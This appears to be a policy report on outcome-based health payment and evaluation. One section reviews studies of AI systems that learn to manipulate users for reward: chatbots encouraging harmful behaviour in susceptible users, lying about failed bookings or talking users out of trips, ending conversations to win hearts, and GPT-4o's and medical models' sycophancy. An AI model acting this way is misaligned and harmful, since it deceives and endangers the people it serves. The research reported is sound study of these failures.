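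In *JAMA Cardiology*, Ankur Gupta and colleagues reported on about 115,000 Medicare patients with heart failure. After adjustment for risk, the share readmitted within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties were in force, but the share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

Deaths after discharge were already rising before the programme was announced. In a 2018 paper in *JAMA*, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues divided about 8 million hospital stays into four periods, two before Congress announced the programme and two after. Among patients with heart failure, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 after the announcement and by 0.52 after the penalties began. The last rise was 0.25 points larger than the first, or about one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. Deaths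 from pneumonia also rose faster, but deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among people who died without being readmitted, as we would expect if hospitals had turned sick patients away.

Rohan Khera and colleagues reached a different conclusion the same year in *JAMA Network Open*. They found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but the trend did not change when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties began. Deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5% over the same years. If hospitals were keeping more very ill patients alive until discharge, deaths soon afterwards would rise even with better care. MedPAC also concluded that the programme had not raised mortality.

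Both sides agree that more heart failure patients were dying after discharge, but they disagree about whether the programme sped up the increase. Wadhera and colleagues' results give the sceptics some support. When they instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes deaths in hospital, the penalties were not associated with a significant increase for any of the three conditions. They called for more research and did not claim that the policy had killed people. The programme may well have harmed some patients, but the national death rates don't establish that. Medicare introduced it nationwide at once, with no randomly chosen hospitals left out, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it.

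### How CMS watches for abuse

ACCESS has protections against bad behaviour beyond its payment formula. According to CMS's *Application Programming Interface (API) Implementation and Data Submission Technical Office Hour* (2026), an organisation can remove a patient only if she has moved away, wants to leave after the first 90 days, has lost contact with the organisation, or is no longer clinically eligible. To claim lost contact, the organisation must have tried to reach her at least three times over at least 30 days. To claim ineligibility, it must give a diagnosis code and a written explanation. These rules make it harder to invent a reason, but an organisation can still make its service so annoying that patients choose to leave, although those patients count against it.

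CMS also checks insurance claims and clinical data for signs of overtreatment, and it can remove organisations that persistently overtreat patients. It can audit any submitted value, request device logs and take back payments. Some rules reward organisations for being honest about patients who shouldn't have enrolled. If a patient joins because she says she has high blood pressure, but home readings show that she doesn't, she generally has to leave unless she takes medication for it or qualifies in another way. An organisation that submits those readings can keep up to two months of payments for her, while one that hides them loses everything it received for her.

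The public directory will adjust each organisation's results for how ill its patients are. JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model Expanding Technology-Supported Care Options* noted that CMS had not explained how it would do this, or whether the adjustment would affect payment. CMS has promised to publish its method and let organisations request corrections. The payment formula it has since released accounts for a patient's starting measurements but not for other differences, such as whether she can afford her medicines. CMS argues that setting targets relative to the starting point reduces the incentive to avoid patients who are far from good control. This holds for blood pressure, but two people who start at 160 can still have very different chances of reaching 145.

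Another complaint comes from NAACOS, an association of accountable care organisations, which warned in *ACCESS* that separate streams of data from each new company could add to family doctors' burden and make patients' records less clear. CMS's rules partly address this. They require updates to a patient's doctor only when care begins, when it ends and when the patient needs more intensive care elsewhere, and Medicare pays the doctor about $30 for reviewing an update, up to about $100 a year. But a doctor who receives updates only at those points may not notice bad advice the app gives in between.

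Some of the software will also have had less scrutiny than usual before patients use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires some digital health devices to be authorised before sale. Its TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets manufacturers supply such devices to ACCESS organisations without authorisation if they follow a plan agreed with the FDA for limiting risks and collecting data. CMS requires the organisations to tell patients that the device is part of a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data, and to get their consent.

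TEMPO could produce evidence about devices that would otherwise stay off the market. But manufacturers may later use that evidence to apply for full authorisation, so the same blood pressure reading could help both to earn a fee and to get the device authorised. If the reading is too favourable, both decisions will be based on an overstated benefit.

### The control group and the first results

Unlike the readmissions programme, ACCESS has a randomised control group. When an organisation checks whether someone can enrol, CMS assigns about one eligible person in ten to the control group for 12 months. The organisation has to warn people about this beforehand. Because CMS makes the assignment, the organisation can't steer healthier people into its own programme and leave sicker ones for comparison.

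The evaluation will use insurance claims and surveys, among other sources. Claims are particularly useful because they exist for both groups and continue after a patient quits. If patients in ACCESS avoided physical therapists but ended up in hospital more often, evaluators could see it in the claims. But the control group may have no comparable home blood pressure readings, which would leave evaluators little to compare with the outcome Medicare is paying for.

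A small control group also makes effects harder to detect. The earlier example trial needed 1,800 people in two equal groups to detect a 2 mmHg difference in blood pressure. With nine people in the programme for every one in the control group, it would need about 5,000. The trial to detect a 10% reduction in deaths would need about 200,000 people instead of 72,000. ACCESS might eventually become that large, but few of its organisations will have enough patients to be evaluated separately. The evaluation could therefore find that the programme is beneficial on average without detecting that one company's advice is harmful.

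CMS may also shrink or drop the control group after the first year. That would be unfortunate, because by then companies will have had more time to learn what raises the fee, and the programme may be larger. CMS plans to accept applications until 2033, and its original application document allowed for adding more conditions. According to CMS (2026), private insurers with 165 million members have also committed to align with its payment approach, but the randomised evaluation covers only people in Original Medicare, which the government runs directly.

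No patient can complete a full year before July 2027, and organisations will have until early September to submit results for those who joined on the first day. But organisations can report early successes in depression and in muscle and joint pain, so the first final scores could reach CMS in January 2027. Those scores will be a poor guide to how the programme is going, because an organisation has an incentive to report a success early and to wait if the patient hasn't yet improved.

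## Do AI systems learn to influence users to raise their own score?

Surgeons and companies can read a report card or a payment formula and adjust what they do. A learning system can adapt to its score without understanding it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised it. If influencing users raises the score, the system might learn to do so even if nobody planned it.

### Predicting what patients want

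In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin applies this argument to software that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Doctors want to respect these patients' wishes, but most patients have left no written instructions, and the people who speak for them don't reliably know what they would choose.

Sharadin argues that training rewards a model equally for learning a patient's preference and for steering that preference towards its prediction. He imagines a doctor whose hospital has a model called Happy Patient, which predicts that a patient prefers radiotherapy to surgery. When the patient says he prefers surgery, the doctor tries to protect the model's accuracy score by offering him gruesome pictures and statistics about deaths during operations. Nobody would accept this from a doctor, but a prediction could have a similar effect by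 itself, since hearing that you prefer something can make you prefer it.

Sharadin accepts that any prediction a patient hears may influence him, and objects only to influencing patients in order to make predictions more accurate. A hospital can make sure its doctors gain nothing from the model's accuracy, but he says researchers have no way to show that the model itself lacks an incentive to influence patients for this purpose. He concludes that ethics boards should block research involving patients until developers can assure them that the incentive is absent, and that hospitals should not use these models in the meantime.

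But whether training rewards influence depends on where the data come from. If patients recorded their preferences before anyone showed them a prediction, the model can't change those answers and can become more accurate only by fitting them better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), from which Sharadin takes his definition of an incentive, treats ordinary training on a fixed distribution of data as free of this problem. Sharadin's demand therefore seems too strong for a model that developers train this way and don't update afterwards, although its predictions could still sway patients by accident.

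Scoring a model on what patients say after they see its prediction creates an incentive to influence them. Suppose a hospital tries two versions of a model on similar groups of 100 patients who can still speak for themselves. Version A predicts 65 patients' preferences correctly and shows its predictions only to doctors. Version B predicts only 60 correctly, but it shows each patient the prediction before asking what she wants, and 10 of the 40 who disagree change their minds. On old records, A scores 65 and B scores 60. In live use, A still scores 65 but B scores 70, so a hospital that keeps the version with the higher live score will choose the one that changes patients' minds.

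Retraining on new patients falls between these cases. As with other performative predictions, the new model would fit preferences that the old one had helped to form, but the algorithm would not compare ways of influencing people and keep the most effective. Sharadin's example also leaves less opportunity for influence, because an incapacitated patient cannot read a prediction or confirm it. His argument applies more strongly to advisers that talk to their users and learn from the replies.

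### Which training methods find the incentive?

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They suspected that developers could expose a hidden incentive by changing the training method but not the score, and built very simple tests to check.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by one point. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect every time. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it has learned to increase its rewards by changing its own future circumstances.

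Ordinary training almost always passed the test. Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round had a higher reward at the comparison, so it was more likely to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. A company that compares many versions of an app and keeps the winner does something similar.

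Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed even without a population. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its current reward. The algorithm then credits that increase to the current choice instead of the previous one.

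The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over it. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and very frequent comparisons, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

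Swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service, in which a system predicted which kind of article each user would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. By the end, the audience was typically a single type of user. The researchers had built these forms of influence into the simulation, so it doesn't show how strong they are in real news services. Population-based training caused the extra change only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that testing a weak system is a poor way to find out what a stronger one will do.

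A health programme would have another reason to hesitate over swapping, which weakens the reward for every kind of lasting influence, including the kind a health adviser is supposed to have. Suppose a company rotated several versions of a blood pressure coach among groups of users every week. A version that drove away the sickest users would raise its successor's score, but so would a version that got people into the habit of taking their tablets.

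The systems in these experiments were tiny, and the agent in the cooperation test had only one adjustable number. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that later studies found recommender systems can also have incentives to influence their users. Researchers have proposed objectives meant to remove such incentives, but Williams and colleagues doubt that any of them is sufficient under realistic assumptions. Their own experiments studied whether language models learn to influence users.

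### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like those rated up and fewer like those rated down.

In one setting, which resembled therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. Before training, almost all of the chatbot's replies were unproblematic. Within a few rounds it began to encourage harmful behaviour, and its replies became more extreme with more training.

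Realistically, not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved appropriately with the vast majority of the others. The results held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the chatbot could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

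This makes the behaviour difficult to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, didn't help much either, because training on user feedback often left the model's scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

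The researchers tried two ways to prevent the problem. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the overtly harmful conversation, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

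In one setting, users wanted to book travel but the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the filter was added, it instead learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which is harder to recognise as dishonest. A health chatbot that couldn't arrange an appointment might similarly learn to persuade a user that she didn't need one.

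A judge model could detect the overt harm in the therapy conversations, but only when given the kind of conversations used in training. An outside auditor would usually have to ask the developer for these. The chatbot's written reasoning was of limited use because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning also may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

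These results all come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that a system could learn the same behaviour even if only a small minority of real users resembled the susceptible simulated ones. They also got similar results with Gemma-2 models several times the size of the original model. However, their simulated users gave many clear ratings, while real users rarely rate anything.

### Ratings from real users

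Meta has run a comparable experiment with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained Llama models partly on the heart emojis that people attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. If 2% of users were susceptible to harmful flattery and reacted at the usual rate, about one message in 50,000 would get a heart from one of them, which is still 20,000 hearts in a billion messages.

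Han and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would earn a heart. They then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the chatbot's reward. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
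|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% higher | about 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% higher | about 16% lower | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so goodbye messages are about twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. This hardly matters in casual conversation, but a health adviser that ends a conversation early may not find out about a symptom such as chest pain.

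The experiment confirmed with real users that a chatbot can learn to exploit a quirk in how people give ratings. It did not measure anyone's health, and even the helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' preferences. The researchers also found that their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people tend not to reward a chatbot for refusing. They relied on the safety score to counteract this.

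### The GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

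The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment separating the ratings' effect from that of the other changes, such as the use of memory from earlier conversations.

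Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. It did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

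The health-related evidence is thinner. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reports that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. VentureBeat (2025) attributes a similar exchange that circulated at the time to an account that posts critical commentary on AI, which had written the message as an example rather than as a real patient. It is still worrying that the chatbot could reply this way, but we can't tell from these reports how often it did or whether anyone stopped a treatment as a result.

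### Medical chatbots that agree too easily

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often chatbots agree with medical errors. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of names for the same drug. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same painkiller, for instance, so it makes no sense to ask why one is safer than the other. The researchers had already established that the models could match the names, so ignorance could not explain a failure to object. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 such requests. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21.

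Simple changes made the models reject far more of the requests. With a prompt that allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate from 12% to 100% on a separate set of cancer drugs. However, the retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

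Those models are now old, but *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in newer ones. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a particular diagnosis over three turns, without mentioning any new symptoms. When the patient was wrong, the models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of the list 23.2% of the time. The rate rose to 43.0% for a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors.

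The two commercial models did better than most. When the patient's wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 2.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B, an older model, agreed half the time, and a version of it with extra medical training agreed 26.2% of the time.

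A patient who expressed doubt without suggesting another diagnosis changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular disease. The doubting patient gave no medical reason to reconsider, though some of the changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard and a model's first answer could be wrong.

Neither study involved real patients or tested whether training on ratings had caused the agreement. Other evidence makes ratings a plausible cause. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and concluded that it probably came from how developers train them. Manoranjan and colleagues cite another study in which models trained to be warmer validated more false beliefs. Models may also learn some sycophancy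 from their initial training text, and Williams and colleagues say it is still unclear how much each source contributes.

Manoranjan and colleagues open with a case in which a chatbot's agreement with a patient may have contributed to his death. In 2025 an elderly man with leukaemia became convinced, with the chatbot's support, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors whose research the chatbot had cited contradicted its claims. By the time he agreed to treatment it was too late, and he died of the cancer. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether training on ratings influenced the chatbot's replies.

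### From ratings to health outcomes

None of the systems in these experiments learned from health outcomes, so we can only infer whether an adviser that did would behave similarly, and there are reasons to think it would and reasons to think it wouldn't. For example, a chatbot that praised someone for giving up her blood pressure tablets might get a thumbs up, but her next reading would probably be higher. A score based on that reading would therefore discourage some of the flattery that user ratings encourage.

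The protection is weaker when the outcome is self-reported. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* considers someone who fears that she has caught HIV from a door handle. A good therapist would help her test the fear against experience. A sycophantic chatbot might take the fear seriously, list unlikely ways it could be true and then soothe her. This might improve her answers to an anxiety questionnaire while reinforcing the fear itself. The paper's claim about reinforcement rests on clinical theory, not on measurements in patients.

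Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than an emoji is. A developer whose target is users' blood pressure in six months will be tempted to add a quicker reward, such as a rating after each conversation, which would bring back the incentive to flatter.

The experiment in which 2% of users were susceptible suggests that a health programme might not notice its chatbot manipulating a small group. Suppose a depression chatbot learned to persuade that 2% to give questionnaire answers 5 points lower than they otherwise would, and treated everyone else properly. The programme's average would fall by only 0.1 points, too little for anyone to investigate. But training adjusts the chatbot's behaviour towards each kind of user, and persuading a susceptible user would earn it the full 5 points.

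## How can anyone tell whether the advice improved health?

Once a programme gives its advice to everyone, it has no record of how similar people do without the advice. Its managers can compare this year's users with last year's, but other things will have changed. Doctors may have started prescribing a better drug, or the follow-up readings may be taken in summer, when blood pressure tends to be lower. The same problem has made the dispute over Medicare's readmission penalties hard to settle.

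A randomised comparison supplies the missing Y(0), the outcome without the advice, because the people who don't get the advice go through the same seasons and have access to the same new drugs. Randomisation doesn't correct measurements that overstate the benefit or recover data from people who drop out, so evaluators still have to measure both groups in the same way and follow up with people who leave either group.

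### People, clinics and waiting lists

Assigning each person separately usually requires the fewest people. With the standard deviation of 15 mmHg assumed earlier, a trial needs 900 people in each group to detect a 2 mmHg difference in systolic pressure. Adjusting for people's starting readings reduces this to about 460 if starting and final readings correlate at 0.7, because the starting readings then account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the final ones.

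This design works badly for software that advises clinicians. A doctor who learns something from a warning about one patient will probably use it on the next, who may be in the control group. Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians or whole clinics. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so 50 patients from one clinic provide less information than 50 from different clinics. To compensate, the trial has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

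design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With 50 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. The unadjusted trial would then need about 3,560 people in 72 clinics, instead of 1,800 people.

A health system that wants all its clinics to have the advice can introduce it to them in random order. The clinics still waiting serve as the control group. Researchers have to allow for changes over time, because the patients with advice come, on average, from later months. The comparison ends when the last clinic starts, so this design can't detect a harm that takes years to appear or one caused by a later software update.

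A small permanent control group avoids that problem, though CMS has promised to keep the one in ACCESS only for the first year. If a service leaves 5% of its users without advice, it needs about 9,500 users, including about 475 controls, to detect the 2 mmHg difference. The control group can't be much smaller, because detecting that difference takes at least 450 controls, however many users get advice. A service with 100,000 users could therefore leave just 1% of them without advice and still have enough controls.

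### Is it fair to withhold the advice?

In early 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during each visit and shows a red alert for serious concerns. For the other half, the tool recorded alerts without showing them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the death of one patient in this control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool had recorded several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs.

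This case raises the question of whether Penda should have given the tool to everyone. About 40% of visits in the control group ended with a red alert outstanding, but very few of those patients came to serious harm. An infant also died in the group with the tool, after alerts that the clinician may not have seen. We can't tell from these two cases whether the tool saves lives.

Withholding advice at random is easiest to defend when informed people don't know whether the advice does more good than harm. In the CAST trial of heart rhythm drugs, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Once there is good evidence that some advice helps, researchers should give it to the control group too, and test only whether a new version is better. They could also send everyone the most urgent warnings, such as an alert that a baby's oxygen is low, and randomise the rest. A developer that gives untested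 advice to everyone avoids deciding whether to withhold it, but exposes more people to any harm and makes that harm harder to detect.

### Estimating from old records

When a trial would be slow or risky, researchers sometimes try *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new one would perform. They look for patients who got what the new policy would have recommended, and give more weight to those who were unlikely to get it under the old policy.

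For n patients,

estimated value of the new policy = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here Yᵢ is patient i's outcome, aᵢ is the action taken and xᵢ is the patient's record. π(a | x) is the probability that a policy chooses action a for a patient with record x. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting* because patients count for more when the old policy was unlikely to choose the action they received.

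Suppose a blood pressure app chooses at random between suggesting a daily walk and arranging a call from a pharmacist. It arranges the call for 25% of patients with severe hypertension and 50% of those with mild hypertension. Its developer is considering a policy that always arranges a call for severe cases and suggests a walk for mild ones.

| Patient | Hypertension | Action taken | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Fall in mmHg |
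|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Severe | Call | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | Severe | Walk | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cath | Mild | Walk | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dan | Mild | Call | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The estimated average fall under the new policy is (4 × 12 + 2 × 4) ÷ 4 = 14, compared with 6 under the old one. But 14 is a larger fall than any of the four patients had. Such errors would average out over thousands of patients, but four are too few. Researchers often use *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients and gives 56 ÷ 6 = 9.3. This estimate is less erratic but has some bias in small samples. It still depends heavily on Ann. If her blood pressure hadn't changed, it would be 1.3, and the new policy would look worse than the old one.

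The method assumes that, for each kind of patient, the old policy sometimes took every action the new one recommends. If the app had never arranged a call for anyone with severe hypertension, its records couldn't show what such calls achieve for those patients.

It also assumes that no unrecorded cause influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is safe for an app that chooses at random with known probabilities, but not for doctors. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 100 patients who look unwell and withholds it from 100 who look well, without recording how anyone looked. Of the unwell patients, 30 die with the drug and 40 would have died without it. Of the patients who look well, 10 die. The two groups seem alike in the records, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated death rate for never giving the drug is 10%. The true rate would be 25%, which is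 worse than the 20% under the doctor's policy.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis. Doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the right balance. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. It divides each stay into four-hour blocks, and in each block it sorts the patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of both treatments. The reward in training was 90-day survival, which is a hard endpoint.

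Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system would have suggested. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took this as a sign that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. That claim goes far beyond the evidence, because nobody had yet treated a patient on the system's advice.

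Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already shown how such a result can arise. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar system on sepsis records and compared patients' death rates with the gap between the suggested and actual doses. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero, but the pattern looked much the same for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses a policy could suggest were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so patients whose treatment was close to the suggestion were mostly on small doses.

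Weighting didn't solve the problem. With one weighted method, never treating anyone seemed the best policy, because the patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors were less ill to begin with. The method also discarded nearly all the data, because an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the learned policy's recommended treatment throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks instead of the usual 13.

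So few patients remain because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If doctors agreed with a system half the time in each block, they would agree with it throughout a 14-block stay for only one patient in 16,384.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues made a similar criticism of the AI Clinician itself, reporting that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug policy scores well only because the method keeps the healthiest patients. They added that their own system couldn't have gained from leaving people untreated, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors had given. This is a fair answer to the charge against their system, but they also concede that the method can rank a terrible policy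 above experienced doctors.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, there was even less evidence for the recommendation. They stressed that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and needed prospective testing.

No published trial seems to have randomised patients to the AI Clinician's doses. The closest evidence comes from trials of its general approach of giving less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. CLOVERS, a US trial published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis either to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, which was not a significant difference. A system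 that tailors doses to each patient might still do better than either approach, but CLOVERS gives little reason to expect the large benefit estimated from the old records.

Later projects have had the same shortage of usable patients. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports that its estimate for a sedative-dosing policy was based on an effective sample of 3 patients out of 2,531, and 8 out of 274 at a second site. The researchers said this was too few. Off-policy evaluation is more useful for small changes to current practice, because more patients will already have been treated as the new policy recommends, and for choosing which policy to test in a trial.

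Even a perfect estimate would describe what happens if doctors follow the system's advice, and they may not. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) therefore compares how often critical care doctors chose the best treatment after seeing AI advice with how often they would have chosen it by always following that advice. But the study relied on experts' ratings to define the best treatment, so it too measures decisions rather than patients' health.

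### Test scores for chatbots

Developers of health chatbots often report how well their models answer test questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. A panel of 262 doctors wrote criteria for a good reply in each conversation, such as advising emergency care or asking for a missing detail. Another language model checks the chatbot's reply against the criteria, and the score is based on the share of available points the reply earns.

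HealthBench measures whether a reply contains what doctors think it should. This is useful because bad answers are unlikely to improve anyone's health. But nobody acts on the replies during the test, so a chatbot could earn full marks with an answer that a real user would misunderstand or ignore.

Independent researchers have also tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined how urgently it told people to seek care. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the researchers varied 60 written cases in 16 ways and compared the 960 replies with the judgement of three doctors. The chatbot did well on cases of medium urgency, but the care it recommended was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies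 and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The ones it missed included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the early stages of respiratory failure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) notes that playing down the symptoms raised the odds of a less urgent recommendation nearly twelvefold, which is worrying because people often do this. The 960 replies came from only 60 cases, so the percentages are less precise than they look. They also may not match the error rate among real users, whose problems are different.

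Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested language models with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever that person would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

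| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out details the model needed, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its reply. The models' results on medical exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict these failures, so there is reason to doubt tests in which one language model plays the patient for another.

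The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is really ill might try harder. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also out of date, and a newer model's questions might be better. But a higher test score alone wouldn't show that this problem was solved. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for these tools and thinks human clinicians still triage better.

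### Fewer errors, but are patients healthier?

Penda's 2025 study had clinicians using a language model with real patients. It covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult looked for errors in the notes from a random sample. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The effect on patients was much less clear:

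| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | About 35% | About 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | About 57% | About 49% |
| Patients not feeling better about a week later | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patients who made an unplanned return visit | 6.2% | 6.0% |

Neither difference in the patients' results was statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call to ask how they felt. The raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet nearly everyone who answered felt better. Many of these patients probably had illnesses that pass without the right treatment. A large fall in errors might therefore barely change how people feel a week later, but it could still matter a great deal to the few who are seriously ill.

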